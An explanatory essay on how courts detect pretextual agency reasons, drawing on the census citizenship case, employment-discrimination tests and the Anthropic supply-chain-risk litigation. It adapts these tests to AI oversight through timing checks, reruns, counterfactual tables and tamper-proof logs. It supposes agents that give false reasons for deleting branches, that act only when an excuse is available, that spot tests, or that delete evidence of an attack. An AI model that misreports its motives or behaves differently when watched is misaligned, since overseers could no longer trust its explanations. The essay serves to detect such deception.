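These burdens fall on anyone who wants to change a policy, in either direction. In *State Farm*, the court's demand for reasons saved a regulation. Law & Liberty's *The State Farm Case and the Promotion of Deregulation* argues that close review nevertheless deters regulation in general, presumably because an agency must justify each new rule before it can take effect. If so, counting the bad decisions that courts strike down would miss the decisions, good and bad, that review deters agencies from attempting.

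Black also worried that judges who demand better reasons can start deciding policy rather than law. A judge who dislikes a decision can nearly always find some consideration that the agency discussed too briefly. The *State Farm* majority tried to guard against this by saying that an agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative. The agency did have to discuss airbags, because its own rule already allowed them.

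### What judges now decide for themselves

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. But in *Seven County* (2025), which involved a different kind of question, the Court continued to defer to agencies and reduced the procedural burden of environmental analysis, according to Caputo.

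Together, the decisions roughly match the type of review to what judges know. Judges are experts in reading statutes, so they can judge an agency's legal conclusion directly, whatever reasons it gives. They are not experts in emissions or crash tests, so on those subjects they still ask whether the agency's explanation is sound. Bolinder wants courts to settle the law first and only then review the agency's reasons deferentially. Otherwise a court might spend its time on how well an agency had explained something it had no power to do.

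It is unclear how much the deference courts are supposed to give agencies affects how often agencies win. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* examined 1,558 agency readings of statutes that appeals courts reviewed from 2003 to 2013. The courts upheld 71% of them, and agencies won almost 25 percentage points more often when the court applied *Chevron* than when it didn't. But Stiglitz (2026) compared periods with different deference rules and found no consistent link between the rule in force and how often agencies won. Both findings could be true if judges tended to apply *Chevron* when they already thought the agency was right.

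## How do courts detect pretext, and would their tests work on an AI?

Pretext is a stated reason that hides the real one. Courts detect it by comparing the stated reason with what officials did before and after the decision. Many of those comparisons would also work on an AI, and some would work better because an overseer can make an AI decide again under different conditions.

### A reason found after the decision

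The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The census counts everyone in the United States every ten years, and the count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. In March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department had asked for better citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in voting. States, cities and advocacy groups sued, arguing that many noncitizens would not respond and that some states would lose seats and federal money as a result.

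Ross was allowed to add the question. Nearly every census from 1820 to 2000 had asked at least some people about citizenship or place of birth, and five justices found that he had reasonably weighed the value of the data against the risk of fewer responses. But a different five sent the decision back to his department because his only stated reason "seems to have been contrived." Chief Justice John Roberts was the only member of both majorities. He relied on a series of facts:

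1. Ross began working to add the question about a week after he took office, and nothing from that time suggests he was thinking about the Voting Rights Act.
2. His policy director didn't know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale."
3. The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act.
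4. The Justice Department's civil rights division became interested only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.
5. Ross's own staff and advisers contributed heavily to the Justice Department's letter requesting the question.
6. After sending the letter, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau.

Roberts accepted that no single step was improper. New secretaries often arrive with plans, ask other departments for support and have lawyers work out a legal basis. A court also can't reject a decision just because the official also had political or unstated reasons. But here the stated reason seemed to have played almost no part in the decision. Ross said he was answering another department's request, but he had gone to great lengths to get that department to make it.

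The last fact on the list may be the most useful to an overseer, because anyone can observe it without access to private papers. A department that really needed the data should have been interested in a better way to get it.

Most of the other evidence came from papers that courts rarely see. The official record at first made the request look routine. Ross then added a memorandum disclosing that he had been considering whether to add the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The challengers demanded the rest of the record, and the two sides agreed to add more than 12,000 internal pages. The trial judge later found those pages enough to prove pretext on their own. Without the memorandum, the courts might have seen only the request and a reasonable response to it.

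### Should a good reason be enough?

Justice Clarence Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the Supreme Court had never before struck down an agency's decision only because it doubted that an adequate reason was sincere. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. The policy director might have approached the immigration offices because citizenship data would be useful to them too. A senior civil rights official had drafted the Justice Department's letter, and five other department lawyers had reviewed it. The department's officials might have declined to meet the Census Bureau's staff because they expected the staff to try to talk them out of the request.

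Ross had also changed his plan after hearing from the Bureau, combining the question with existing government records. Thomas thought this showed a willingness to listen that was inconsistent with pretext. He warned that a judge who distrusted an administration could arrange the facts into "an eye-catching conspiracy web."

Thomas is right that the six facts are not independent pieces of evidence. If Ross wanted the question for several reasons, including the Voting Rights Act, that alone could explain both his early start and his search for support elsewhere. It explains less well why nobody mentioned the Act at the beginning.

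In *Reconceptualizing Pretext's Role in Administrative Law*, Murray (2020) argues that an adequate reason should be enough even if the agency doesn't believe it. Judges decide whether police had grounds for an arrest without asking what the officer was thinking, and review laws without asking whether legislators were sincere. Murray adds that having to state a reason makes officials weigh the arguments more carefully, even if they don't believe the reason they give.

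The ban on pretext is also easy to evade. It applies only when an agency believes none of its stated reasons, so the agency can add one it does believe, or list many reasons and hope a court accepts one of them. If a court sends the decision back, the agency may return with another pretext. Murray thinks the rule therefore encourages longer explanations without making them more honest.

These are good arguments that the rule catches very little. The argument about careful thinking is weaker, because it works only if officials look for reasons before they decide, and Ross's policy director was looking for one afterwards. Searching for a reason after the decision also makes an adequate reason less informative, just as picking the best of four explanations does.

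### Disproving an employer's reason

Murray would still let pretext count as evidence that an official acted for a forbidden reason, such as race. Employment law works this way. The standard test comes from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), in which Percy Green, a Black mechanic, said his former employer had refused to rehire him because of his race. The test has three steps:

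1. The worker makes an initial case, for example by showing that he was qualified and that the employer rejected him but kept looking for someone else.
2. The employer states a lawful reason.
3. The worker tries to prove that the stated reason is a pretext.

The company said it had rejected Green because he took part in an illegal protest that blocked roads to its plant. This was a lawful reason, but the Court held that Green must have a chance to show it was a pretext. He could do this by showing that the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something equally serious.

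Proving that the stated reason is false does not necessarily prove discrimination. Murray gives the example of an employer who blames budget cuts when firing someone for incompetence, perhaps to spare their feelings. In *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993), a trial judge disbelieved the employer's reasons for firing a Black supervisor but thought the real cause might have been personal dislike. The Supreme Court held that the worker did not automatically win. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the Court held that a jury may still infer discrimination from a false reason and the worker's initial case, without further proof.

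Courts were still using the test in 2025, when Thomas and Justice Neil Gorsuch questioned whether it was a good way to decide which cases should go to trial.

An overseer should also keep the two questions separate. If an agent says it chose some branches because they were merged, and this turns out to be false, it may have been hiding something serious or may only have gone by their names. An employee suing for discrimination has to prove a bad motive because the court may order the employer to pay, but an overseer can refuse permission without proving one.

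### A supplier that the government said it feared

A recent case depended on whether officials had acted as though they believed the reason they gave. Anthropic supplied Claude to the Department of War, as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, under terms that banned its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or invoke a law that could force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

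Anthropic refused publicly on February 26. The next day, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced on social media that he was directing his department to label the company a supply chain risk. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The relevant law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

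In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*. Her main findings were that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk. She also found signs of pretext and cited the census case.

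The first sign of pretext was that the four-page memorandum justifying the label was dated March 2, the first business day after Hegseth's announcement. He signed the formal decision a day later. The Department had recorded no concern of the kind the memorandum described before February 27, even though it had vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a Top Secret clearance. The government pointed out that officials are allowed to start with a preference. Lin replied that in the case the government cited, the agency had spent six weeks reconsidering.

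The reason also changed. On March 17, the memorandum's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Department had installed it. A week later, in his next statement, Michael dropped that claim and discussed the risk of altered updates instead.

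Finally, the government didn't act as though it feared Anthropic. On March 4, the day after the formal decision, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Federal agencies later discussed using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, for sensitive work. The email is stronger evidence, because Michael had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat two days earlier. The later discussions involved other agencies, so they show less about what Hegseth believed in March.

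The government argued that courts should defer to its predictions about security, and that Anthropic's hostility and questions about one military operation gave it reason to distrust the company. It said it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had made no public statements. It also argued that officials who wanted to punish criticism would have broken off negotiations, but these had continued.

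The government also argued that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. If so, even a good contract would not have made the Department safer, so safety would not explain why officials kept negotiating for one.

The Department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged that exclusion in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. That court took a more favorable view of the government's case and refused in April to suspend the exclusion, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a conflict.

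In September, the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the government's position. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who voted with the majority, calling the model "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no "evidence of maliciousness."

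In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree. The government had appealed an earlier temporary order by Lin, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

The two courts applied different laws, so neither ruling shows that the other was wrong. The rulings also suggest why Murray and Roberts disagree. Claude may be an unpredictable black box, which would give the Department an adequate reason to exclude it. Even then, officials may have acted for another reason. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

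### Turning the signs into tests

An overseer can look for the same signs in an AI's behavior, though each can have an innocent explanation:

| Sign of pretext | What to check in an AI | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The decision came before the reason | Do the logs show the reason before the choice? | The AI had a preference but would have dropped it if a check had failed |
| Someone searched for a rationale | Did the AI try other justifications first? | It was correcting a mistake |
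| The reason changed under challenge | Does the AI give the same reason each time? | It had several real reasons |
| Nobody wanted an alternative | Does the AI accept another way of meeting its stated aim? | The alternative has a hidden cost |
| Like cases got different treatment | Does the AI act the same way wherever the reason applies? | The cases differ in some relevant way |
| Conduct contradicted the reason | Do the AI's other actions fit what it claims to believe? | The AI is often inconsistent |

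Timing is the easiest sign to check. If an agent listed the branches to delete at 10:02 and didn't check until 10:05 whether they were merged, the check did not produce the list. The check could still have mattered if the agent would have taken any unmerged branch off the list. Even a reason that appears in the logs before the decision may not have caused it, since a model may lean toward an answer before it writes any reasoning.

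The overseer can also offer an alternative, as the Census Bureau did. If the agent says it wants to delete the branches only to shorten the list, the overseer could suggest moving them to an archive. An agent with that aim should accept unless archiving has some drawback. If it keeps arguing for deletion but can't name a drawback, the overseer has reason to doubt the stated aim.

Comparing similar cases is useful when the stated reason applies widely. Suppose 40 branches are merged and untouched for 90 days, and the agent gives those two facts as its reason for deleting 14 of them. If all 14 have "tmp" in their names and none of the other 26 do, the stated reason doesn't explain why the agent chose those 14. The Court let Green make this kind of comparison.

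Contradictory conduct is weaker evidence of pretext in an AI than in an official, because language models sometimes contradict themselves even on plain factual questions. Suppose that officials contradict their stated reasons in 60% of cases of pretext and 10% of honest cases, a likelihood ratio of 6. If an AI did so in 60% of cases of pretext and 40% of honest ones, the ratio would be only 1.5. The overseer should therefore look for contradictions that serve a purpose. An agent that claims its target is only a simulation but deletes the evidence of its attack is more suspicious than one that gets a date wrong.

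### Making the AI decide again

Nobody could rerun Ross's first year in office without the Voting Rights Act. With an AI, an overseer can often restore the original situation, change one fact and see whether the decision changes. Suppose three agents all claim to delete branches because they are merged. The overseer presents each with four versions of a branch, 100 times each, and counts how often it proposes deletion:

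| Branch | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, "tmp" in its name | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| Merged, ordinary name | 3 | 95 | 95 |
| Unmerged, "tmp" in its name | 96 | 4 | 94 |
| Unmerged, ordinary name | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Agent A decides which branches to delete by their names, so its stated reason is false. Agent B acts on the reason it states. Agent C deletes a branch if it is merged or if its name contains "tmp".

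If the original branch was merged and had "tmp" in its name, removing the stated reason wouldn't distinguish A from C, because it would barely change either agent's behavior. The overseer also has to test a merged branch with an ordinary name, which C would propose deleting and A wouldn't. A court following the census decision would probably not call C's explanation a pretext, because the stated reason is one of C's real reasons. But an overseer shouldn't be satisfied with the explanation, because C would still delete a colleague's unfinished work in a branch called "tmp-payments".

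A pretext can also pass the test. Ross might have dropped the citizenship question if his staff had found no reason a court would accept. Removing the Voting Rights Act would then have changed his decision, even though he cared about the Act only as a justification. An agent that has learned to act only when it can offer an acceptable excuse would pass too. To detect this, the overseer could run the agent in an isolated copy of the system where it needs no approval and gives no reasons. If it then deletes unmerged branches too, its only reason for checking whether branches were merged was to get permission.

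The agent may recognize the altered situation in a rerun as a test, especially if a careless change leaves a note elsewhere that still describes the branch as merged. Some tasks are hard to rerun because they take days or depend on people who can't repeat their part. And 100 reruns show how an agent tends to behave, but that tendency may not have caused one particular deletion.

### What is easier with an AI, and what is missing

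Courts limit their inquiries into officials' motives partly out of respect for another branch of government. The Supreme Court called such inquiries "a substantial intrusion," and Justice Thomas feared that opponents would use demands for testimony and documents to harass officials. An overseer who owns or operates an AI has much less reason to limit its inquiry. The overseer can keep complete logs and question many copies of the AI, all started from the same point, though logs of users' work may contain private material.

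Researchers can also look inside the model, as they did to predict whether it would use a hint. An overseer could look for a similar signal that an agent had decided on a deletion before it checked the branches. But researchers usually have to develop such a measurement using cases where they already know the cause, and the measurement may not work for a different motive or model.

Courts can question officials under oath and punish them for lying. An AI faces no comparable penalty, and its answer about its own motives is just another explanation. This difference may matter less than it seems, since the census challengers won without Ross's testimony. The Supreme Court had blocked his deposition, so they relied mainly on documents.

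Those documents are harder to replace. Many of them came from people who were just doing their jobs, not trying to create evidence for a court. The policy director didn't share Ross's motive or even know what it was, and the Census Bureau's staff opposed the question. When one agent does a whole task, it may be the only author of the reasoning, the messages and the final report. A separate program should therefore record which commands the agent ran, which files it opened and when. The agent shouldn't be able to alter that record, so that a reviewer can use it to test the agent's claim that it checked a branch.

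Tests for pretext also assume a fairly stable motive. Ross, for example, pursued the same question for more than a year. A model may choose for different reasons when someone rewords its instructions. Its developer may also replace it with a new version next month, and a finding about the old version may not hold for the new one.

Murray warns that an agency may respond to a finding of pretext with a better pretext. Training an AI that fails these tests to pass them might likewise only make its stated reasons appear earlier in the logs, so developers should keep some of the tests out of training.

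### Auditing the system instead of its reasons

Courts will face these problems as agencies use AI to make decisions. Caputo reports that federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, of which 445 were "high-impact". If a court asks an agency to explain an AI's decision, the agency can have a model write a convincing explanation. A court that checks only that explanation may learn little about how the system works or how often it is wrong.

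Caputo proposes "deference to audit" instead. Courts would ask whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, rather than rely on the agency's expertise. The agency would keep a dossier on the system's purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. A large enough change to the model would count as a change to the rule it applies, so the agency would have to repeat the required procedure.

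This is attractive because an auditor can measure results that an explanation only describes. If an agent deletes 10,000 branches a year, an auditor who checks 300 random deletions and finds no mistakes can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the deletions were bad. One audit can also cover many decisions, which Caputo expects would reduce the burden on agencies and courts.

But up to about 100 deletions a year could still be bad, and the audit would not identify them. The problem is worse when each mistake harms someone. If an AI decides 100,000 benefit claims and is right 98% of the time, 2,000 people get the wrong decision. Someone who has lost their income needs to know why the system rejected their claim, and a high accuracy rate gives them nothing to challenge. Courts would still have to require reasons for individual decisions, at least when someone contests one.

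An audit of accuracy also requires someone who knows the right answers. That requirement is reasonable for merged branches and many benefit claims, but there is no agreed answer to whether a census should ask about citizenship. In such cases the auditor might measure only whether the AI follows the agency's policy, and the agency's stated reason for that policy could still be a pretext.

Officials could also use the audit to conceal their motives. Suppose two systems both pass, and an official picks the one more likely to reject a group of applicants the official dislikes. The dossier might be accurate and the system might work as described, but the official's stated reason for choosing it could still be a pretext. A court would need the older tests to examine that choice, starting by asking when the official first compared the two systems' results.

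Hegseth's formal decision included the legally required statement that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but Lin's court found no evidence that anyone had considered one. An agency could also treat an audit requirement as a formality, particularly if it chose its own auditor and standards. Courts would therefore have to examine how the auditor did the work, which may be as technical as the decisions they were trying to avoid judging.

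The auditor could also test the AI's stated reasons by rerunning a random sample of decisions, each with its stated reason removed. If the decision changed in 90% of the sample, a court would have some grounds for taking the AI's explanations seriously in untested cases. If it changed in 10%, the court should look for other evidence of why the AI decided as it did.
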